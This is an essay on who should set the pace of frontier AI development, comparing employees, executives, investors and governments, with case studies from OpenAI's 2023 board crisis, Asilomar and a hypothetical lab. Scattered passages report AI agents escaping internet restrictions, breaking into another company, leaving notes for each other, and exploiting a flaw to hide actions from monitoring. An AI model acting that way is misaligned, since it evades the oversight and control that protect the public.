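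Anderson, quoted in Maden (2026), writes that most workplace governments in the United States are "dictatorships", because bosses are largely unaccountable to those they govern. In IPPR's *How employers rule our lives*, she accepts that any complex organisation needs a hierarchy, but questions why the staff have no say in how it runs. She answers that the state made this the rule, mainly through employment at will, the default under which an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason or none.

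Shareholders can own a company without its executives having nearly unlimited power over the staff, which weakens the argument from ownership. In Germany, shareholders still own companies with more than 2,000 workers, even though employees elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the top executives. The board's chair, who usually comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, acting as investigator and judge in its own case, it used a power that American law gives employers and could take away.

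Anderson's account supports giving employees a say in how their employer governs them, but it gives less support to letting them set the pace of AI development for everyone. The public doesn't take orders from Anthropic, so Anthropic doesn't govern it in quite the way Anderson has in mind. Her use of "private" does fit the public's position, because executives set the pace as though it were nobody else's concern. If a lab's staff elected every director, they would end private government over themselves, but the public would still have no say in the pace. A staff-run lab could race as hard as any other, perhaps harder if the staff owned most of the shares.

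### "Honestly, no one"

Amodei himself has denied having a mandate. He told Anderson Cooper of CBS News's 60 Minutes that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." The listing for 60 Minutes' *The President's Pardon, Anthropic, Chess Boxing* (2025) dates the broadcast to 16 November 2025. A clip spread again online a year later, and the Townhall column, which quotes a post sharing it, wrongly dates the interview to November 2026.

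The admission matters because Amodei thinks his decisions affect everyone. Nobody elected the local baker either, but bakers don't need a mandate to choose how much bread to make. In September 2026 he told CNN that AI ultimately "belongs to all of us", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. If that is true, ownership alone doesn't entitle him or his investors to decide the pace.

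Amodei's answer to the problem is regulation, which he has called for repeatedly. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about AI, thinks this comes too late. His *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) responds to a post in which Amodei said he wanted legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Lovely argues that any such process would begin with the question of whether to build the technology at all, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else. Lovely thinks the public gets at most some input into the details. For example, Anthropic once consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude, but companies decide whether and how to use such input.

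Lovely also points to a CBS interview from September 2026, in which a reporter asked Amodei whether he would give the technology up to the government. Amodei said he would, to the right combination of governments, then said he didn't know about handing it over but favoured some kind of joint oversight, which would take years to arrange. He reasoned that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. This fear is reasonable, but he also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027, so joint oversight might well begin after the decisions it was meant to govern had been made.

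Lovely's claim that no public would vote to build AI that could replace human labour is weaker. In the two American polls that offered both answers, more people wanted AI companies to slow down than to stop. Neither poll included a question about replacing human labour, so the results don't refute his claim, but they give it little support. His point about who decided doesn't depend on this claim, because nobody asked the public, whatever its answer would have been.

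Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, made a related objection when Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, Greer said these leaders believed they were the right people to write AI rules for everyone, and called that belief "horseshit". Greer thought their warnings deserved attention but wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts, civil society and the communities most affected. This objection to the industry writing the rules, whatever those rules require, would apply almost as strongly to a staff union that drafted a pause and expected Congress to enact it unchanged.

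### OpenAI in November 2023

The OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman complicates the view that corporate law settles who should decide. The nonprofit board that controlled the company at the time had a legal duty to put OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity ahead of profit. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

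Other investors pressed the board to reinstate Altman. On 20 November Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to join him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. They complained in a letter that the board had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". That may have been an accurate reading of the board's duties, but it was a poor way to persuade employees who were about to sell their shares. Within two days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

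The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas argue in *We need to democratize AI* that people overrode OpenAI's board so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy. They take no side on whether Altman deserved to be fired. They focus on what they call deliberative accountability, which requires decision-makers to give reasons for their decisions. OpenAI's directors had given hardly any, to the staff or to the public. Landemore and Tasioulas find it alarming that a company, and incidentally everyone else, was at the mercy of four people, and they propose citizens' assemblies to hold such companies to account.

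The directors surely should have explained themselves. A researcher who had to choose between a boss she knew and an accusation she couldn't check would naturally choose the boss. The directors had also struggled to get information. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

The defeat of OpenAI's board is weak evidence that the board lacked legitimacy. Northern Ireland's power-sharing government came out of an elected assembly, and strikers still brought it down within two weeks. OpenAI's board lost mainly because Microsoft could employ the whole company and the staff were willing to move. Better reasons from the board might have kept some of them loyal, though we can't know how many.

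The people who won had no better claim to speak for humanity. Microsoft was protecting an investment, and many of the staff were protecting a share sale as well as a boss they liked. Their victory gave employees no lasting say in how OpenAI is run, and three years later its executives could dismiss researchers without consulting the staff.

Altman can't easily argue that employees should leave the pace of AI development to the people with formal authority. OpenAI's board had formal authority when it fired him in 2023, and he has his job because employees and investors refused to accept its decision. If he said that the board had acted badly enough to justify a revolt, employees who think their executives are recklessly endangering the public could say the same about them.

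### Pauses ordered from the top

Executives have also used their power to slow AI development. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, Axios reported. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got past its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident of additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, and in November it announced its six-week delay to training.

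In each case the company authorised its own pause. Its board could have overruled the executives, and whoever elects the board could have replaced the directors. No public body had to approve a pause or agree that it was safe to end one. OpenAI said it would restart once it was confident, and OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met that condition.

Executives' authority to order a short pause is fairly easy to defend. A company may stop its own work, just as an engineer may decline a task, and its rivals remain free to continue. Shareholders also have little reason to object, since it is usually good business to find out how a model escaped before training a stronger one. Executives who pause for a month therefore don't need to show that they have authority to act for humanity.

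The weakness of these arrangements is that the people who promise caution can also withdraw the promise. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for what its models could do. The company then rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's warning about what happens when one developer pauses alone may be correct, in which case keeping the pledge could have been a mistake.

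Still, nobody outside Anthropic had a vote on the change. Under earlier versions of the policy, the board approved revisions after consulting the company's own trust. Some researchers may have joined because of the pledge, and some legislators may have thought it made a law less urgent. If Congress had made the pledge law, Anthropic would have had to argue publicly for its repeal, and might have lost.

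The change also weakens the employees' position. They have a strong case when they insist that a company keep its commitments, but they lose that case if the company can rewrite those commitments whenever they become inconvenient.

### A foundation and a trust

Both companies have a body meant to protect the mission from people who want to make money. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that took its present form in October 2025, when the company restructured after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Foundation started with about 26% of the business, and it appoints and can remove the business's directors. The Foundation's safety and security committee can order the business to hold back a release, and on safety questions the directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' returns.

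The foundation could therefore overrule Altman on a pause, whether he wanted one or opposed it, but it might be reluctant to. When the restructuring took effect, Altman sat on the foundation's board, and all but one of its directors also sat on the board of the business they were supposed to supervise. The best check may be the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can take OpenAI to court if it breaks its commitments to them. Voters in those states elect them, which gives the public a limited connection to what OpenAI does.

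Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees own no shares and choose their own successors. A special class of stock lets them elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, up to a majority of the board. People with no shares have no financial reason to hurry, so the trust deals fairly well with one objection to letting executives decide the pace. But Anthropic picked the original trustees, and the public can't remove them.

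Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. The company described this as a safeguard in case an untested design went wrong. Since Anthropic's stock market debut, the founders' jointly held share has carried just over half of the votes on most shareholder matters. The trust's independence now depends heavily on whether changes to the arrangement are among those matters.

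The White House accord would add a board committee at each company to fix safety problems, but the accord is voluntary. Like the foundation and the trust, such a committee can hold executives accountable, but none of these bodies asks people outside the companies what they would accept.

### How the four claimants compare

Investors have a narrower claim than executives. Their money entitles them to vote on directors and to refuse further funding. A fund may decline to pay for the next training run, much as a researcher may decline to work on it. If all the large investors agreed to withhold funding until a lab slowed down, they would have to explain, as joint strikers would, why their combined refusal should decide the pace for everyone else. Investors who fund faster development rarely have to give such an explanation, although they also help set the pace for people who haven't invested.

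Executives have more formal authorisation than employees, but mostly within the company. In relation to outsiders, the two groups' claims are much closer than workplace law makes them appear. Elected governments have a stronger claim than either group on authorisation and accountability, even when they use it poorly.

| Test | Employees | Executives | Investors | Elected governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
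| Authorisation: who gave them the power? | Weak. A staff vote can speak only for the staff. | Strong inside the company, because directors appoint them. Outsiders gave them nothing. | Strong for electing directors, because they own shares. Ownership gives them no mandate from outsiders. | Strongest, because citizens vote for them, but only within one country. |
| Accountability: who can overrule or remove them? | Weak. Employers can dismiss them, but scarce skills blunt the threat and the public has no say. | Mixed. Boards can dismiss them, but founders hold just over half of the votes on most matters at Anthropic, and OpenAI's board lost in 2023. | Weak. They can lose what they invested, but outsiders can't remove them. | Fairly strong. Voters and courts can overrule them, though often slowly. |
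| Competence: are their decisions better? | Strong on how current systems behave, because they see the logs. Unproven on forecasts and on how much risk is worth taking. | Mixed. They see the whole business and can ask their staff, but commercial pressure gives them reasons to ignore the answer. | Weak on safety, because most see little of the systems and limited liability hides part of the risk from them. | Weak on technical detail in late 2026, because the labs hold most of the evidence. They can hire experts and are used to weighing competing interests. |
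| Affected interests: do they hear those who bear the results? | Weak. They could consult patients or people whose jobs are at risk, but nothing obliges them to. | Weak. They hear from customers, but people who only bear the risk have no regular way to reach them. | Weak. They hear mainly about returns, and many people at risk own no shares. | Better, because every adult citizen can vote and lobby. Foreigners and children can't vote. |

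## How could a pause begun by insiders pass to public control?

Elected governments have the best general claim to decide the pace of AI development, but lab employees may notice a danger months before any government does. A pause might therefore have to start with employees who have no right to decide how it ends. Molecular biologists were in that position in 1974. Over the next three years, decisions about their research passed from eleven scientists to a federal agency and, in one city, to a council advised by eight residents.

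### From eleven scientists to eight residents

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A biologist at another laboratory phoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria got out, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years other researchers had found an easy way to make recombinant DNA, so many laboratories could soon try similar experiments.

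In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they didn't already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting for early 1975. They couldn't enforce any of this, but researchers seem to have complied.

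The meeting took place that February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, nearly all of them scientists, along with a few lawyers and over a dozen journalists. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. The precautions for riskier work included special laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The participants wanted a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous microbes, to stay off limits for the time being. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that were stricter than Asilomar's in places, but they bound only researchers who took public money.

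That same summer Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council held public hearings and asked Harvard and MIT to pause the riskier work for three months, then extended the pause. Meanwhile eight residents, none of whom did this kind of research, spent about four months studying the question and hearing from scientists on both sides. They included a structural engineer, a nurse and a former mayor who sold heating oil. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions such as monitoring the health of laboratory staff. The council turned their advice into a law that also covered private companies and banned the most hazardous class of experiment.

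### Who wrote the question

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the halt. The historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut develops this criticism in "Remembering the Future" (2015). Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda and kept to whether laboratories could contain the organisms, a question their own profession was best placed to answer. Hurlbut thinks people have since remembered the meeting as proof that scientists should judge when a technology needs public attention and which parts of it do. Legislators then wait to hear from scientists, who have already settled what the argument is about by the time the public joins it.

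The meeting's defenders reply that the participants were competent to judge laboratory safety, had only a few days, and would probably have agreed on nothing if they had also debated the engineering of human beings. The participants also didn't prevent others from taking up the neglected subjects. A presidential commission studied human genetic engineering in the early 1980s, and the NIH's advisory committee, which by then had members from outside science, later reviewed gene therapy proposals in public.

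The defence explains the agenda of one short meeting fairly well. But the question stayed narrow after the meeting, when Cambridge asked its residents only whether the research would endanger health and safety. The residents could demand better precautions, but nobody had asked them what the research was for or who would profit from it. Lab employees could narrow a debate about AI in the same way. If they ask a public body whether a monitoring system is good enough, its members may never discuss whether anyone should build the model, or how long patients can wait for it.

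### Where AI companies differ

Berg doubted that anyone could easily repeat Asilomar. In 2008 he pointed out that most of the researchers involved in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many biologists had since joined companies. AI lab employees also work for companies, and they have seen OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers.

A biologist who ran her own laboratory and joined the 1974 pause was postponing her own experiments, whereas an engineer who refuses to start a training run delays her employer's project. Once the biologists had agreed on terms, the NIH could enforce them by withholding grants. No public funder could put that kind of pressure on a frontier lab, which gets its money from investors and customers. The seven-month halt set the biologists back some time and perhaps a few publications, while a similar delay could cost a lab billions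 of dollars.

The evidence also developed differently. No recombinant bacterium caused the epidemic people feared, and the NIH began to relax its rules in 1978. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had broken into another company before most of the calls for a slowdown. But public inspectors could detect a frontier training run more easily than gene splicing, because the run needs an enormous data centre, while hundreds of laboratories could join genes with fairly cheap equipment.

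### Conditions for an interim pause

Despite these differences, the biologists' experience suggests how employees could begin a pause without claiming a right to decide how it ends. An interim pause would be defensible under five conditions:

1. The employees state the trigger in advance. Berg's letter named the experiments it covered. Employees who commit themselves before they know which project they will hold up have less chance to use safety as a pretext, and anyone can check whether the trigger has occurred.
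2. They publish their reasons, including evidence against their own view, and leave out only what would help rivals or attackers. OpenAI's directors gave hardly any reasons for dismissing Sam Altman, which Landemore and Tasioulas think is partly why their decision collapsed.
3. They set an end date. If the date needs to move, only the public body may move it, as Cambridge's council did when it extended its own halt.
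4. They refer the question to a named public body that can answer yes or no. To meet Hurlbut's criticism, its members must also be free to change the question.
5. They promise beforehand to accept the answer. Otherwise they are just lobbying the public body while holding up the work.

None of these conditions applies to one engineer who simply declines to take part.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar commitment for companies. It ranks how much power an organisation hands over to democratic processes, such as elections or assemblies of randomly chosen people. At level 1, the company asks for advice but need not follow it. At level 3, the public's decision binds the company. At level 4, the company also commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a stated event occurs, for example when it is about to release a certain kind of model.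 Employees can also agree in advance to refer a decision to a public body when a stated event occurs, but they can bind only themselves. If the public body told the lab to cancel the run, managers could still look for other people to start it. A level 4 commitment signed by the company would therefore be better than anything its staff could arrange alone. Ovadya and colleagues warn that handing over more power is risky when participants are badly informed, because the organisation may have to carry out a poor decision.

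A trigger set in advance can also miss a danger that nobody foresaw. Few people would have thought to list models leaving notes for each other in a shared software store. A broader trigger, such as any model reaching the internet without permission, would have caught what OpenAI's models did next, but it would also cause more false alarms.

### An invented refusal

At Halden, a hypothetical lab, 60 engineers are responsible for starting large training runs. In January, 45 of them publicly commit not to start any run meant to automate AI research if the lab's monitoring software misses more than 5% of the rogue actions that outside evaluators plant to test it. In June, the company schedules such a run, and the software misses 30%.

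The 45 engineers refuse to start the run for 60 days but carry on with their other work, including the security of models customers already use. They publish the test results and mention that the software did just as badly before the previous run, which caused no harm. They ask a public body to decide whether the new run should start. Halden's managers submit their own case, which includes a letter from patients who hope the model will speed up the search for a drug.

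If the public body told Halden on day 40 to go ahead, the engineers would return to the task. Anyone still unwilling to do it could ask for a transfer or resign, but could not organise another refusal. If the body asked for 30 more days, the engineers would wait, and the body would be responsible for the extra delay. If it gave no answer by day 60, the engineers would start the run.

Many engineers would hate to end the refusal because officials hadn't replied. An engineer who thinks the run could kill millions will ask why an official's silence should decide whether it goes ahead. She may still have a case for refusing in order to prevent harm, but she would then be relying on her own estimate of the danger over everyone else's, and she would need much stronger evidence than a failed software test. The deadline also gives managers a reason to stall, so the engineers should say publicly what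 information the body needs from Halden and by when.

The engineers could easily spoil their case. If they chose the 5% limit after seeing the June result, managers could fairly suspect that no result would have satisfied them. If on day 30 they also demanded that Halden drop its military contracts, they would be using a safety commitment to win a different argument. Even if they kept to all five conditions, the delay would still harm people like Maria's father, who has two years to live and would lose two months.

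### A citizens' assembly on the pace

Halden's engineers need somewhere to send their question, and one option is a citizens' assembly. Its members are usually chosen by lot to reflect the population, and they hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global assembly that would be independent of both labs and national governments.

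Landemore and Tang think labs and countries race mainly because each fears that the others won't hold back. They compare this to a stag hunt, in which the hunters catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each country should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that the other will. Nobody has to force them to, but each needs good evidence of what the other is doing, from a source both can trust. Landemore argues that evaluators who are hired by the labs and judge them against the labs' own limits can't provide this by themselves, because a rival government has no reason to trust them.

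This depends on the payoffs. If racing while the other country holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice however much the two countries trust each other. President Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China, so he may well think the payoffs favour racing even if China holds back. An assembly might persuade him or his voters otherwise, but reassuring him about China's behaviour wouldn't be enough.

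A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had described how a worldwide discussion might run, though on the broader question of what AI should be for. People would first give their views through chatbots such as ChatGPT, which had more than a billion monthly users by June, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months. Smaller groups would then test and rewrite the draft in live online discussions. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the draft. Landemore suggests that the United Nations convene the global assembly, partly so that the companies don't control the process.

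Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that AI models can misrepresent people's views. An investigation by *The Economist* found that the models' apparent values were sometimes more secular or individualist than those of any society. Company involvement is another problem. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that companies usually decide which questions the public may discuss, and may leave out those that most threaten their business. The pace of development is likely to be one of those questions.

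No court could enforce the assembly's conclusions. Landemore compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades. Experience with national assemblies suggests that their influence depends heavily on what politicians promise beforehand. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French climate assembly "without filter", but he and the French parliament later dropped or weakened many of them. In Ireland, an assembly's recommendations on abortion led to a 2018 referendum in which voters changed the constitution.

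No one could assemble the world's citizens within Halden's 60 days either. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* sensibly proposes that an assembly meet before an emergency to set limits within which officials may then act quickly. The assembly could have decided the previous year how reliable the monitoring had to be, so it wouldn't have to rule on Halden's run in June. The engineers would then apply a standard that members of the public had chosen, which would be much easier to defend than one they had written themselves.

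### Himmelreich's objection

"Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2022), by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI. He argues that much of what AI developers do doesn't involve the kind of political power that needs democratic authorisation. Legislatures, agencies and courts already govern technology, he argues, so new forums would duplicate their work. Participation also takes time and money, which some people have far more of than others, and those who take part can overlook the interests of those who don't. Himmelreich would rather make the officials who carry out public decisions more democratic.

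His argument about authorisation is convincing for most AI products, since a company doesn't need everyone's approval to change a chatbot's tone. It is much weaker for the pace of the whole field, which exposes people to serious risks whether or not they use AI. An assembly that met once to set limits would also be far less burdensome than constant consultation.

People disagree about democratising AI partly because they mean different things by it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues distinguish four meanings in *Democratising AI*: letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, sharing the profits, and sharing influence over decisions about it. A company that gives everyone a free chatbot has democratised AI in the first sense, without giving anyone a say in the pace of development.

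Himmelreich's point about duplication is harder to answer. Congress hadn't set a pace by December 2026, but that doesn't mean an assembly should set one instead. Voters could demand that Congress decide or give an agency the power to decide. On this view, Halden's engineers should send their question to officials who answer to an elected government and can hire people to check the logs.

### Employees on the board

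Under codetermination, the German system that gives employees seats on supervisory boards, the board can require executives to get its approval for certain kinds of decisions. A lab with a similar board could require approval for its largest training runs. Employee directors would then see the confidential evidence and vote before a run began, so engineers would have less reason to refuse to work on it afterwards.

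The public would still have no say if employees held seats on a lab's board. Employee representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software designed to cheat emissions tests. Their presence did not obviously protect the people who breathed the fumes.

There is also little reason to expect employee directors to slow a company down. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies founded just before and just after a 1994 law ended employee board seats for smaller new companies. They reported in 2021 that the seats had little effect on wages and that companies with employee directors tended to invest more.

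An older German law, from 1951, is closer to what a lab would need. It gives shareholders and workers in coal and steel companies equal numbers of board seats, and a neutral member can break ties. If a public body appointed the neutral member at a lab, staff and shareholders would have to persuade an outsider whenever they disagreed. But if they agreed to race, they could outvote the neutral member.

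### Stopping unsafe work until an inspector rules

In Sweden, a safety representative can order work to stop if it poses an immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health and the employer won't fix the problem. The work stays stopped until an inspector from the Work Environment Authority decides whether it may continue, and the representative doesn't have to pay for the delay if the inspector disagrees. This comes close to meeting the conditions for an interim pause, because the law specifies when work can be stopped and which public body decides whether it resumes.

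A similar law for AI could let a designated engineer stop a run when a model escapes its test environment, and require an inspector to rule on the stoppage within days. The engineer could act without colleagues going on strike with her, and managers couldn't lawfully punish her for stopping the run.

The objection is that such rights mostly protect workers from dangers to themselves, whereas an escaped model mainly endangers other people. Nuclear power is a better precedent here. American reactor operators, licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, may shut down a reactor they believe is unsafe, which also protects people nearby.

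The right would still cover only a small part of what worries lab employees. It would apply to an immediate danger, such as a model breaking out, but not to a fear that AI will be uncontrollable in three years, so employees couldn't use it to set the overall pace. It also depends on somebody recognising the danger, which OpenAI's on-call staff failed to do in June 2026. An AI inspectorate would need enough technical staff to overrule an engineer within days, or it would tend to accept whichever side explained itself better.

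### Evaluators inside the labs

By December 2026, companies had made more progress on bringing in outside evaluators than on any of the other routes. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had both promised to do this on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for embedding evaluators in companies. Outsiders used to test a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Such late tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI's own timeline of the incident supports the argument.

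Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block what they publish. It can demand the removal of customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR may tell the public what kind of material was removed and whether METR agrees.

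METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic. In May, it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026).

OpenAI moved more slowly. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the company for three weeks in July and August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had removed.

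On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. But those inspectors work for the state, which can order a bank to change what it is doing. METR's researchers, whom Anthropic chose to invite, can publish a warning, and Anthropic can still start the run.

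Evaluators can still do a great deal to help a public body decide. At Halden, they measured the 30% failure rate, so officials didn't have to take the word of either the engineers or the managers. Their reports would also help meet the condition that employees publish their reasons, because a report by outsiders is harder to dismiss as the complaint of a few unhappy staff.

### Who could receive a referral today

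In December 2026, Halden's engineers could have written to several bodies, but none was well suited to deciding whether a training run should start.

| Possible recipient | What it could do | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department | Test models and advise officials | Power to stop a training run |
| A committee of Congress | Hold hearings and demand documents | Power to decide without passing a law |
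| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Take OpenAI to court if it broke its commitments to them | Similar commitments from most other labs |
| European Commission | Ask companies to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe, and fine them if they refused | Direct control over training in the United States |
| United Nations | Bring governments together, or convene an assembly | Power to enforce an answer, and agreement among its members |
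| Global Citizens' Assembly | Organise a discussion among ordinary people | A mandate to decide on AI |

Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, write that António Guterres was leaving as UN Secretary-General at a critical moment for international AI governance. The two countries that matter most, the United States and China, had shown little enthusiasm for Amodei's proposals. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks told the labs they were free to slow down on their own, while China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering. The Global Citizens' Assembly existed, but it was starting with climate change, as Patel and Wilson (2025) explain in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*

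Within the United States, CAISI probably had the most relevant expertise. But its staff answered to a president who had rejected a general slowdown, so engineers who referred a run to it would have had to be ready for an answer they disliked. The public might not have trusted that answer. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts on AI safeguards more than the federal government or the industry. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without removing the power to suspend development, the commerce secretary could at least bind the company.

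A randomly chosen body could also have some influence over labs without a general AI law. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans who would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three sets of principles for models to follow. CAISI would analyse the options, and companies that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three. The council would address how models behave, not how fast they improve, but the government could also make federal contracts conditional on following a rule about when a training run must wait. A lab could still refuse to follow the rule, but it would lose its federal business.

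Until something like this exists, employees drafting a trigger should ask officials beforehand whether they would accept a referral and how soon they could answer. A state attorney general who has agreed to reply within 60 days would be more useful than a UN panel that doesn't know about the plan. If no official agrees, the employees can still stop for a short fixed period and publish their evidence, but they shouldn't claim to be waiting for a public decision.
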